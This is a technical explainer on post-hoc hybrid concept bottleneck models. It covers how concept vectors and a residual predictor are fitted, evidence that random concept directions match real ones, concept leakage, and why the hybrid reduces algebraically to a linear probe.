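# Post-hoc hybrid concept bottleneck models: adding a residual predictor to a frozen network

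## Concept bottlenecks, frozen backbones and the accuracy gap

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an input for a list of human-readable concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) computes the scores from an existing network's internal representation, without changing the network. It is usually less accurate than the original network. The hybrid version (PCBM-h) recovers most of the lost accuracy by adding a second predictor that uses the internal representation directly instead of the concept scores. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced both versions.

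### Predicting through named concepts

Dermatologists do something similar to a concept bottleneck by hand when they examine a mole under magnification. Two of the signs they look for are the blue-whitish veil and irregular streaks. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* (Tognetti, Cartocci and colleagues, 2021) defines the veil as an irregular blue blotch under a whitish, ground-glass haze, and the streaks as brownish to black lines of uneven thickness and length at the lesion's edge. *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* (Kato, Horimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes a seven-point checklist in which a veil counts 2 points and irregular streaks count 1. A total of 3 or more makes the lesion suspicious, so these two signs together are enough.

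In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network detects the signs instead of a doctor, and learned weights replace the checklist's fixed points. Suppose the network outputs 1 when a sign is present and 0 when it is absent, and the rule for "malignant" is 2 × veil + 1 × streaks − 2.5. This example is invented, but its weights come from the checklist. The result is 0.5 when both signs are present and −0.5 when only the veil is.

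Such a number is a class score, or logit, and can take any value, positive or negative. The model computes one for each class and picks the class with the highest score. To turn the scores into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the score for "benign" is 0, a score of 0.5 for "malignant" gives that class a probability of 62 percent, and a score of −0.5 gives it 38 percent.

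*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the idea its current form. Earlier systems for recognising faces and animals had lost ground to networks that predict directly from pixels. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn almost any such network into a bottleneck by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the human label for its concept. They tried several ways of training the model. In the independent version, the class predictor learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, it learns from the concept network's outputs, including their errors. In the joint version, both parts train together, and a weight sets how much the concept labels count relative to the final task.

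Koh and colleagues claimed two benefits for the design. The first is that people can read the model's reasons. A radiologist can ask whether the model would still grade a knee as severely arthritic if the score for "narrow joint space" were lower, and find out by changing that score. The second is that people can correct the model. If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can overwrite the value and the prediction updates. In the lesion example, changing "streaks" from 1 to 0 lowers the probability of malignancy from 62 to 38 percent and changes the diagnosis from malignant to benign. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee x-rays by supplying true concept values. Correcting two concepts per image cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale from 0 to 3.

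Both benefits depend on each concept score tracking the concept it is named after, which training doesn't guarantee. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept labels too little weight in joint training on the x-rays, supplying the true concept values at test time made the predictions slightly worse. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image. Even when the concept scores are perfect, changing one shows how the model responds but isn't evidence about what causes the disease.

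### Labels and accuracy

The original concept bottleneck model needs a human label for every concept on every training image. CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used, has 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, which makes about 1.3 million labels. These were noisy enough that the researchers replaced them with a majority vote per species. Few datasets have comparable labels. Of all the image tasks on which Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested their method, only the bird task had the labels that the original model requires.

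Concept bottlenecks can also reduce accuracy, though the loss varies by task. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found no loss, and their joint and sequential models had a slightly lower error than the unrestricted network (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the unrestricted network got 17.5 percent of species wrong, the joint model 19.9 percent, and the independent and sequential models about 24 percent. The tasks probably differ because radiologists grade arthritis using the same ten signs that served as concepts, so the concepts cover nearly everything that matters for the grade, whereas no such rule ties a bird's species to the 112 attributes. The joint model did better than the other two on birds because its training could adjust the concepts to suit the task, which can also make them harder to interpret.

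Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe the general problem as an information bottleneck. Information missing from the concept list cannot reach the prediction, and people can rarely list every useful concept. They also point to a separate source of error that a longer list of basic concepts would not fix. Suppose a class applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor scores the class with a weighted sum, so if each concept alone raises the score enough, both together raise it further, and the predictor fails even with perfect and complete concepts.

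Six years of work have narrowed the accuracy gap but not closed it. Many newer models use concept labels generated by a vision-language model instead of by people, and *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) reports that these models are still less accurate than standard image models. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) compares several current methods and finds that all become more accurate as their explanations become less concise. The most favourable recent result comes from *AnyBottle* (2026), which introduces a method that adds concepts one at a time where the bottleneck currently fails. The paper reports accuracy close to that of its black-box reference on six image and two text datasets, with fewer concepts than competing methods that need no concept labels.

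### Starting from a frozen network

Post-hoc conversion mainly addresses the labelling problem. It starts with a backbone, a pretrained network whose weights stay frozen throughout. The backbone turns an input *x* into a list of numbers, the embedding *f(x)*. It can be a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with the final layer removed, or the image encoder from CLIP, a model that maps images and text descriptions into the same space.

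A PCBM represents each concept as a direction in embedding space, called a concept vector. Projecting an embedding onto that direction gives the concept score, a signed number that is not a probability. A sparse linear predictor, called the concept part, then maps the concept scores to class scores. It is sparse because training pushes most of its weights towards zero, which leaves fewer for a person to read.

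Only the concept vectors need concept labels, and those labels can come from a different, much smaller image collection. With CLIP, a text description of the concept can replace the labelled images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared a PCBM with a conventional concept bottleneck model on the bird data, using the same frozen backbone for both. The conventional model needed about 20 times as many annotations to match the PCBM's accuracy. With all the labels, it was slightly more accurate than both the PCBM and the original network, so there is less reason to convert a network when full labels already exist.

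To see what the concepts cost in accuracy, one needs a reference that uses the same embedding without them. The usual choice is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the embedding. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes as a tool for studying networks layer by layer; here the probe stands in for the black box. (For the birds and for one of two skin-lesion datasets, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the original network's own predictions instead.)

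A PCBM is itself a linear classifier on the embedding, because its concept scores are linear functions of the embedding and its concept part is a linear function of those scores. A probe can use every direction in the embedding, but a PCBM can use only those spanned by its concept vectors, of which the skin-lesion model has eight. The accuracy gap between the two comes from this restriction and from the PCBM's sparse weights. The gap can be large. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70 percent for the probe to 52 percent for the PCBM.

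Koh and colleagues had objected to this approach before anyone tried it. They trained linear probes to recover concepts from an ordinary bird classifier, and the probes got 9 percent of concept labels wrong, against 3 percent for a network trained on the concepts from the start. They concluded that anyone who knows in advance which concepts matter should train with them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that even random directions, which represent no concept, can give competitive accuracy, so good accuracy on the final task does not show that the concepts are good.

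### The hybrid

PCBM-h leaves the concept part as it is and adds a second predictor beside it. Once the concept part is fixed, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit another linear predictor on the full embedding and train it so that the sum of the two outputs gives the right class:

**prediction = concept part + residual predictor**

The hybrid model adds the residual predictor's class scores to those of the post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) before the softmax. If the backbone represents a feature of skin lesions that the concept list lacks, the residual predictor can supply it. Removing the residual predictor restores the original PCBM exactly, because training the predictor doesn't change the concept weights.

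"Residual" here has its statistical meaning of what a simpler model leaves unexplained, an idea Yuksekgonul and colleagues took from semiparametric statistics. It is unrelated to the skip connections that give the ResNet its name. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) uses these connections many times inside a network, each adding the input of a block of layers back to its output. The backbone of a PCBM-h is often a ResNet, so both meanings can apply to the same model. The residual predictor is also called a side channel, a broader term for any path by which information reaches the prediction without passing through the concepts.

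A user can change a concept-based model in two ways. A single-image correction replaces a wrong concept score for one input, as when the radiologist strikes out the bone spur, and leaves the model unchanged for the next patient's x-ray. A global edit changes the concept weights, and therefore the model's behaviour on every input. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose training photographs of tables all contained a dog, so the concept "dog" may count in favour of "table". Correcting the dog score on one photograph would help with that photograph only, while setting the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero removes the dog score's contribution to "table" everywhere. They call this edit pruning, and it requires no new data or retraining.

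Either kind of change has a predictable effect in a plain PCBM, because the prediction comes only from the concept part, but not in the hybrid. If the residual predictor adds 1.0 to the malignant score of the earlier lesion with both signs, the total is 1.5, or 82 percent. A dermatologist who sees no streaks in the image then sets their score to 0. The concept part drops to −0.5, which on its own would mean "benign". But the residual predictor still receives the same embedding and adds 1.0, so the total is 0.5 and the model's answer remains "malignant", at 62 percent.

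That answer might be right. The residual predictor may have picked up a real sign of melanoma that wasn't on the list. But it may also have picked up the streaks, in which case the correction fixed the mistake in the concept and left it in the residual predictor. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a direct path from input to prediction prevents anyone from cleanly changing a single concept, because the path may carry information about that concept too. They suggested regularising the path or training it not to use the existing concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still listed the effect of side channels on interpretability as unstudied.

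Although PCBM-h recovers accuracy, it is unclear how much of a prediction still comes from the concepts. Debot and Marra note that in the extreme case a model with a side channel could ignore its concepts completely, and a reader who looked only at the concept weights could not tell. It is also unclear whether, and by how much, changing the concepts still changes the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that pruning a known spurious concept improved the hybrid less than the plain PCBM.

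## How the concept part is built, and whether its scores mean what they say

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fix the concept vectors without using class labels, then use the labels to fit the concept part's weights. No step checks whether the concept scores are correct for the images that the finished model will classify.

### From examples to concept vectors

To learn the concept "stripes", the method needs 50 images with stripes and 50 without. The frozen backbone turns all 100 into embeddings. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard two-class classifier, then finds the flat boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the striped images. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the technique in 2018 under the name "concept activation vectors".

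Repeating this for every concept gives a concept bank. For the CIFAR photographs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 visual concepts from Broden, a collection of annotated images. The concepts include objects such as "dog", settings such as "snow", textures, and image qualities such as "blurriness". The bird model has 112 concepts, learned from the bird dataset's own training images. The skin-lesion model's 8 concepts, which include the blue-whitish veil, come from a separate dermoscopy dataset, Derm7pt.

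With CLIP as the backbone, the concept vector for "stripes" is the text encoder's output for that word. To choose the words, Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class name in ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts, and kept the terms linked to it by five relations (has a, is a, part of, has property, made of). For example, "cat" is linked to "whiskers". This produced 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes. The PCBM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52 percent with the Broden concepts to 60 percent with the text concepts. The researchers warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, so this method suits medical images less well.

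### From concept vectors to class scores

The score for one concept is the embedding's projection onto the concept vector:

**concept score = (embedding · concept vector) / (length of the concept vector)²**

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, the vector for "red" is (1, 0) and the vector for "flower" is (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. An image with embedding (2, 0) scores 2 for "red" and 1.2 for "flower". The embedding points along "red", but the image still gets a sizeable "flower" score because the two concept vectors overlap. The formula scores each concept separately, so it doesn't correct for the overlap.

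The concept score also omits the offset that an SVM adds to the dot product before classifying a concept as present or absent. Zero therefore doesn't mark the border between the two, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is present. This doesn't hurt classification, because the concept part has its own constant term for each class.

The concept part has a separate weight for every pair of concept and class. On CIFAR-100 that makes 170 × 100 = 17,000 weights. To keep the predictor sparse, training minimises a classification loss plus a penalty on the weights, known as the elastic net:

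**loss + λ / (concepts × classes) × [α × sum of absolute weights + (1 − α) × sum of squared weights]**

The absolute-value penalty pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so it makes unhelpful weights exactly zero. The squared penalty pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small weights in place. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the mixing parameter α to 0.99 throughout, which makes nearly all of the penalty absolute-value. How many weights stay nonzero depends on the overall strength λ, which they tuned on a held-out part of the training set.

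The largest weights look sensible. In the skin-lesion model, blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks count most towards "malignant", which agrees with medical knowledge. In the CIFAR models, "flower", "thorns" and "red" count towards "rose". But these weights help explain a prediction only if each score responds to the concept it is named after, such as the "thorns" score to thorns in the image.

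Training a post-hoc concept bottleneck model on its task does nothing to ensure that its concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) write the main types of concept bottleneck as versions of one training objective, with one term for correct classes and another for correct concept scores. For the post-hoc type, the second term has weight zero, and the concept vectors are a fixed dictionary taken from the concept bank. Any meaning the scores have must therefore come from the example images or text encoder used to build the bank, and must still hold for the task's images.

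### Random directions do almost as well

Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random directions can give competitive accuracy. They replaced every concept vector with a random one, drawing the entries from a normal distribution and scaling each vector to length 1. They then froze these vectors and trained only the linear predictor on top, again with an elastic-net penalty. On CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck as they added random directions, and real concept banks did about as well as random banks of the same size. On CIFAR-10, the bird dataset and a synthetic dataset, the real banks were only marginally better.

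Part of the explanation was already known. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that a linear predictor on *k* random concept scores can imitate any linear classifier on a *d*-number embedding, with an expected squared error of at most

**λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²**

Here *w* holds the weights of the classifier to be imitated, and λ_max is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls linearly with the number of random vectors, *k*, and reaches zero when *k* equals the number of entries in an embedding. The bound is weak for small banks. For example, the bird model's ResNet18 produces 512 numbers per image, so 112 random vectors lower the bound by only 22 percent.

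Schmalwasser and colleagues explain that fewer directions can be enough because real embeddings don't fill the whole space. Suppose they all lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions, where *m* is much smaller than *d*. Then *m* unknown numbers describe each embedding, and each random score gives one linear equation in those unknowns. With at least *m* random directions, the equations almost surely have a unique solution, so the predictor can rebuild the embedding exactly and apply the original classifier to it. Both steps are linear, so a single set of weights can perform them together.

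For example, let *m* = 2, call the unknowns z₁ and z₂, and suppose the original classifier computes the class score 3z₁ + 6z₂. If two random directions give the scores s₁ = z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 2z₂, then 4s₁ − s₂ equals 3z₁ + 6z₂ for every image, so a concept part with the weights 4 and −1 reproduces the original classifier exactly. If someone had labelled the two random directions "wing colour" and "beak shape", those weights would look like an explanation. In general, the concept part needs the weights WU(PU)⁺, where the columns of *U* span the subspace, the rows of *P* are the random directions, *W* holds the original classifier's weights, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse.

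This argument proves that such weights exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. A sparsity penalty discourages such weights, because rebuilding an embedding generally takes many scores. Real embeddings may also lie on a curved surface rather than a flat one. In that case the number of random directions needed still grows mainly with *m*, and only logarithmically with *d*, but undoing the projection may take a non-linear predictor. Still, when Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a linear decoder to recover the embedding from random scores, its error fell steadily as they added directions, which supports the argument.

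This does not make the Broden concepts meaningless, and the problem should be smaller for small banks. The skin-lesion model is probably less affected because its 8 concept scores are unlikely to determine a whole embedding, but Schmalwasser and colleagues did not test random banks on that task.

Two sensible concept banks can also yield nearly the same accuracy but different explanations for the same decisions. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) tested this by using GPT-3 to generate the ImageNet concept list a second time. Accuracy barely changed, from 71.95 to 71.89 percent, but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could differ considerably. The concepts in both versions were relevant to the images, so neither explanation was obviously wrong.

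Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at a fixed "number of effective concepts", for example with only about five concepts behind each decision. An embedding is hard to reconstruct from five scores, so a random bank should lose its advantage. This makes accuracy a fairer, though still indirect, test of the concepts.

### Right classes from wrong concepts

A direct test needs images whose true concepts are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They trained a small backbone on images with several objects and froze it. The task was to sort images of single objects into 36 classes. They learned the concept vectors from four sets of images, each with correct concept labels.

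For every set, they measured how often the concept scores were right, then classified the images in two ways. One used a predictor trained on the scores, as in an ordinary PCBM. The other used the correct rule for combining concepts into classes, which works only if each score tracks its own concept.

| Images used to learn the concept vectors | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
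|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Out of distribution, such as abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The important result is in the last row. With the correct rule, only 21 percent of images ended up in the right class, even though the concept vectors worked almost perfectly on the images they came from and the finished model classified every task image correctly. Training only required the predictor to find a weighted mix of the scores that separated the classes, so it did not have to use the "red" score as a measure of redness.

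A concept accuracy of 0.77 is also worse than it sounds, because a detector that always predicted "absent" would have an accuracy of 0.67 for a concept present in one image out of three.

The second row shows that concept accuracy can also be misleadingly low. It fell to 0.70, but the correct rule still gave the right class for 99 percent of images. These concept vectors pointed almost exactly in the true directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for the out-of-distribution vectors. Accuracy probably fell only because the threshold between "present" and "absent" had shifted, with the scores still ranking the images correctly.

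The 21 percent figure should not be taken as an estimate for real models, because Elements is an artificial dataset, the backbone had only five layers, and the researchers deliberately made the shift large. They also found the same kind of problem in natural photographs when they matched concepts between Broden and the bird dataset, such as "beak" with "bill". The more easily a classifier could tell the concept images from the task images, the worse the concept vectors transferred. The correlation was above 0.85, but it was based on only two datasets.

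This suggests training a classifier to separate the two image collections and distrusting the concept vectors if it succeeds easily. The check needs no concept labels for the task. In the PCBMs of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the bird concepts should pass, because they come from the task's own photographs. The skin-lesion concepts at least come from dermoscopic images. The CIFAR models, which apply concepts from Broden to much smaller photographs, probably face the largest shift.

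### Leakage

A concept score can also be right about its concept but contain information about the class, or about other concepts, beyond what the concept's true value provides. This is called leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept in the list covers. If the model encodes signs of spread in the "tumour grade" score, its recommendations improve, but a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly changes the information about spread too.

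They measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each concept, the concepts-task leakage score is

**[I(concept score; class) − I(true concept; class)] / H(class)**

where I is mutual information and H(class) is the total uncertainty about the class. They set negative values to zero and average over the concepts. A second measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

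Concept accuracy misses this almost entirely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, giving the concept labels ten times less weight in the second. Both reached 100 percent accuracy on the concepts and on the classes. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the first model lost no accuracy, while the second scored 67 percentage points below a predictor trained on true concepts. The second model's scores had been on the right side of the threshold, but their exact values also encoded the class.

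Those models learned concepts and classes together, so the class labels could shape the concept scores. The labels can't do this in a PCBM, because its concept vectors are fixed before the labels are used. Its leakage comes from the embedding, which already contains a lot of information about the classes. Projecting the embedding onto almost any direction captures some of that information, and signed, continuous scores can carry much more of it than a 0 or 1 could.

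The Elements experiment confirms that this happens even with good concept vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues scored the four models with a published leakage measure, which is zero by definition for a predictor that uses the correct rule. The model with perfect concept scores had a leakage of 0.56, compared with 0.41 for the one with out-of-distribution concept vectors, so choosing by leakage alone would have favored the model with worse concepts.

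*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary, because a model held strictly to an incomplete concept list can be too inaccurate to use. It calls leakage benign when the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrected concepts. But the argument requires that training also minimise the model's error with all concepts set to their true values. PCBM training doesn't do this, so the argument doesn't show that leakage in PCBMs is benign.

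Espinosa Zarlenga also counts side channels such as the residual predictor as a source of leakage. For a hybrid, it is more useful to treat the side channel separately from leakage in the concept scores, because measures of the latter can miss the side channel completely. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares several designs on Parisini and colleagues' two leakage measures. ECBM, an energy-based model, scores close to zero on both because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck scores 0.05 and 0.01.

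A small residual predictor shows only that the concept part left little to correct, not that the prediction rests on meaningful concepts. Suppose someone added a residual predictor to the Elements model with out-of-distribution concept vectors. The concept part already classifies every image correctly, so the residual predictor would have no mistakes to fix. Nearly all of the prediction could pass through the concept part, even though interpreting the scores by their concept names gives the right class for only 21 percent of images.

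A larger bank can leave less for the residual predictor to add in the same way. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues moved from 170 Broden concepts to 527 text concepts on CIFAR-100, the PCBM's gap to the linear probe narrowed from 18 to 10 percentage points. Having three times as many directions may explain some of that gain, but probably not all of it, since on CIFAR-10 the gap halved, from 11 to 5.5 points, with only 36 more concepts. The same doubt applies to newer methods that decompose the embedding into concepts, which *Concepts from Representations* (2026) found more accurate than using CLIP similarities as scores. The better a set of scores reconstructs the embedding, the less a residual predictor has to add, whether or not the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

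## How the residual predictor is fitted, and how credit is split with the concepts

After freezing the concept part, Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the residual predictor *r* on the embedding *f(x)* in a second stage. They look for the weights that minimise

**average over training images of loss(concept part + r(f(x)), correct class)**

For classification the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class.

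### The second stage

The hybrid adds the class scores of the concept part and the residual predictor before the softmax, and fits the residual predictor by minimizing cross-entropy on the result. If the target were a number, the residual predictor could instead be trained to predict the difference between the true value and the concept part's prediction, but a class label doesn't allow that subtraction. Cross-entropy pushes each class score in proportion to the difference between the label (1 or 0) and the current probability. If the concept part gives a malignant lesion a 62 percent probability of malignancy, the residual predictor starts with an error of 0.38 on that image. At 99 percent, the error would be 0.01 and the image would barely affect the fit. The residual predictor therefore learns mainly from images on which the concept part gives the correct class a low probability, although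 it then adds its scores to every image.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a linear residual predictor, with one weight for each pair of class and embedding entry, plus a constant for each class. They train it for 10 passes through the data with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01. They also penalise the squares of the residual weights (an L2 penalty) with a strength of 0.01. This penalty appears in their training details but not in their printed objective.

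The residual predictor has many more weights than the concept part. In the bird model, it has 102,400 weights (512 embedding entries times 200 species), while the concept part has 22,400, many of which the elastic net sets to zero. The L2 penalty leaves nearly all the residual weights nonzero, so nobody could read them as a short list of reasons.

The idea comes from semiparametric regression, which gives one part of a relationship a fixed, readable form and leaves the rest flexible. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also point to a closely related method for tabular data. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), adds the output of a black-box model to a sum of contributions from individual features. In its example, a model predicts an income of $150,000. A doctorate, a computer science degree and a job in California account for $140,000, and the black box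 adds the other $10,000 for interactions between features. Wang and colleagues penalise the black box during training to keep its contribution as small as possible. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest the same kind of penalty as future work for cases where the concepts are insufficient and the residual predictor dominates.

### How much accuracy comes back

The table shows results using concept vectors learned from labelled images. The original model is a linear probe on every dataset except CUB (birds) and HAM10000 (the larger of the two skin-lesion datasets; the other is ISIC). The last column gives the share of the gap between PCBM and the original model that PCBM-h closes.

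| Dataset | Measure | Original model | PCBM | PCBM-h | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 88% |
| COCO-Stuff | Mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 | 93% |
| CUB | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 92% |
| HAM10000 | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | 94% |
| ISIC | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | 76% |

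AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one, so random ranking gives 0.5. Mean average precision also measures ranking quality, averaged here over 20 object types.

The CIFAR results are the clearest because the gaps are large and the standard errors over 10 random seeds are at most 0.005. The ISIC result is much less certain because the hybrid score's standard error of 0.056 is nearly as large as the gain of 0.065. On HAM10000 the whole gap was only 0.016, so recovering 94 percent of it is a small change.

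Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the three CLIP experiments with concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder:

| Dataset | Original model | PCBM, text concepts | PCBM-h, text concepts | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.874 | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.600 | 0.691 | 90% |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.769 | 93% |

With the richer concept bank, the share of the gap recovered on CIFAR-10 fell from 85 to 75 percent, even though the hybrid became slightly more accurate. The richer bank had already closed half of the gap, which left less for the residual predictor to recover. The share is therefore a poor way to compare concept banks.

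The hybrid's accuracy also depends much less on the concept bank than the PCBM's does. On CIFAR-100, switching from labelled to text concepts raised the PCBM's accuracy by 8 percentage points and the hybrid's by only 1.1.

Other groups have found smaller gains. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues fitted a linear residual predictor with the same objective on a synthetic dataset, a set of animal photographs and two collections of chest x-rays. They had picked datasets on which plain post-hoc models responded poorly to corrected concepts. The residual predictor improved average predictive performance only slightly.

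Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, generally reproduced the accuracy claims, then tested the method on sound recordings. On UrbanSound8K, a dataset of city noises, adding the residual predictor raised accuracy from 0.558 to 0.603 with text concepts and from 0.411 to 0.462 with their other concept bank. The original model scored 0.613. On ESC-50, a dataset of environmental sounds, the original model scored 0.670. The residual predictor raised one PCBM from 0.400 to 0.410 and left the other at 0.280, so it closed almost none of the gap to the original model.

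### The two parts add up to one linear map

The algebra below shows why the hybrid's accuracy depends so little on its concepts. It uses the definitions of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but they do not state this result.

Let *A* be the matrix whose rows are the concept vectors, each divided by its squared length. Then *A f(x)* is the list of concept scores. Let *W* hold the concept weights and *R* the residual weights, with one row per class in each. The hybrid computes

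**class scores = W A f(x) + R f(x) + constants = (WA + R) f(x) + constants**

The matrix *M = WA + R* has one weight for every pair of class and embedding entry, as a linear probe does, so every PCBM-h is a linear probe written as a sum. Conversely, for any linear probe *M* and any concept weights *W*, setting *R = M − WA* gives a hybrid that makes the same predictions as the probe on every input.

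The earlier example with two-number embeddings shows how little this constrains the concept weights. The vector for "red" was (1, 0) and the vector for "flower" was (0.6, 0.8). If the best linear probe for "rose" has weights (1, 1), the concept part and the residual weights must sum to (1, 1). A concept part with weight 1 on "red" and 0.5 on "flower" contributes (1.3, 0.4), so the residual weights must be (−0.3, 0.6). If the weight on "red" is −1 instead, the concept part becomes (−0.7, 0.4), and residual weights of (1.7, 0.6) restore the total. An image with embedding (2, 0) gets a "rose" score of 2 either way, even though redness counts towards a rose in the first version and against it in the second.

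So an unpenalised residual predictor can offset any concept weights, including random ones and zeros. High accuracy in a PCBM-h is no evidence that its concepts are useful, because a hybrid with meaningless concepts could reach the same accuracy by using the original classifier as its residual predictor. This also holds for the birds and HAM10000 if the original network ends in a linear layer on the same embedding, as a ResNet does.

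The L2 penalty weakens the conclusion slightly. Since *R = M − WA*, penalising the squares of *R* means penalising the squared distance between the hybrid's total map *M* and the PCBM's map *WA*. Fitting a PCBM-h is thus the same as fitting a linear probe with a penalty that pulls it towards the PCBM, whereas an ordinary L2 penalty would pull it towards zero. A very large penalty would keep the hybrid at the PCBM, and without a penalty it would become a plain probe if training ran long enough. Stopping after 10 passes also keeps the hybrid closer to the PCBM if the residual weights start near zero. The penalty and the early stop probably explain much of why the hybrid scores slightly below the probe on CIFAR, although it could represent the probe exactly.

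The same reasoning applies to the sound recordings in ESC-50. If the original model was a linear classifier on the same embedding, a poor concept list cannot explain the hybrid's failure to improve, because the residual predictor doesn't need the concepts. Too little training or too strong a penalty would be more likely causes.

Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, had already described the underlying problem for models that add a deep neural network to an ordinary regression on some of the same inputs. The network can also learn linear effects, so any part of a linear effect can be moved from the regression to the network without changing the predictions. They call this an identifiability issue because the data cannot determine how much of an effect belongs to each part. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured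 Networks*, defines the condition formally. The interpretable part is identified only if moving any nonzero amount from it to the other part would change the loss. The concept part of a PCBM-h does not meet this condition unless something besides the loss fixes its weights.

The regression case also shows that the problem can arise even when the residual predictor isn't linear. A deep residual predictor would make the hybrid more expressive than a linear probe, but it could still learn whatever linear function was needed to offset the concept part.

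*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that splits its internal state *h* into a contribution from known concepts, a contribution from unknown concepts, and a remainder defined as *h* minus both contributions. Any error in the concept contributions therefore cancels, and the three terms always sum to *h*. When the researchers removed the remainder, the share of the prediction that came from concepts rose to 100 percent by construction, but the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday sentence completion, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. They kept the remainder and noted that the 100 percent share was not evidence of a better decomposition.

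### Why fitting order and penalties matter

If the predictions don't determine the split between concepts and residual, the training procedure must. A small regression problem, invented for this purpose, shows how. Suppose an embedding has two entries, f₁ and f₂, and the target is

**y = f₁ + f₂**

The entries f₁ and f₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The concept list contains only f₁. In dermatology, f₁ might be irregular streaks and f₂ an unlisted sign that often appears with them.

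Fit the concept part first by least squares. Its weight is the covariance of f₁ with *y* divided by the variance of f₁, which is (1 + 0.5) / 1 = 1.5. The weight exceeds the true coefficient of 1 because f₁ also stands in for f₂, which tends to rise with it. What remains is

**y − 1.5f₁ = −0.5f₁ + f₂**

The residual predictor takes both f₁ and f₂ as input, so it fits this remainder perfectly with the weights (−0.5, 1). The second weight adds the missing f₂, and the first cancels a third of the concept part's weight of 1.5 on f₁. Together, the two parts have weights (1, 1).

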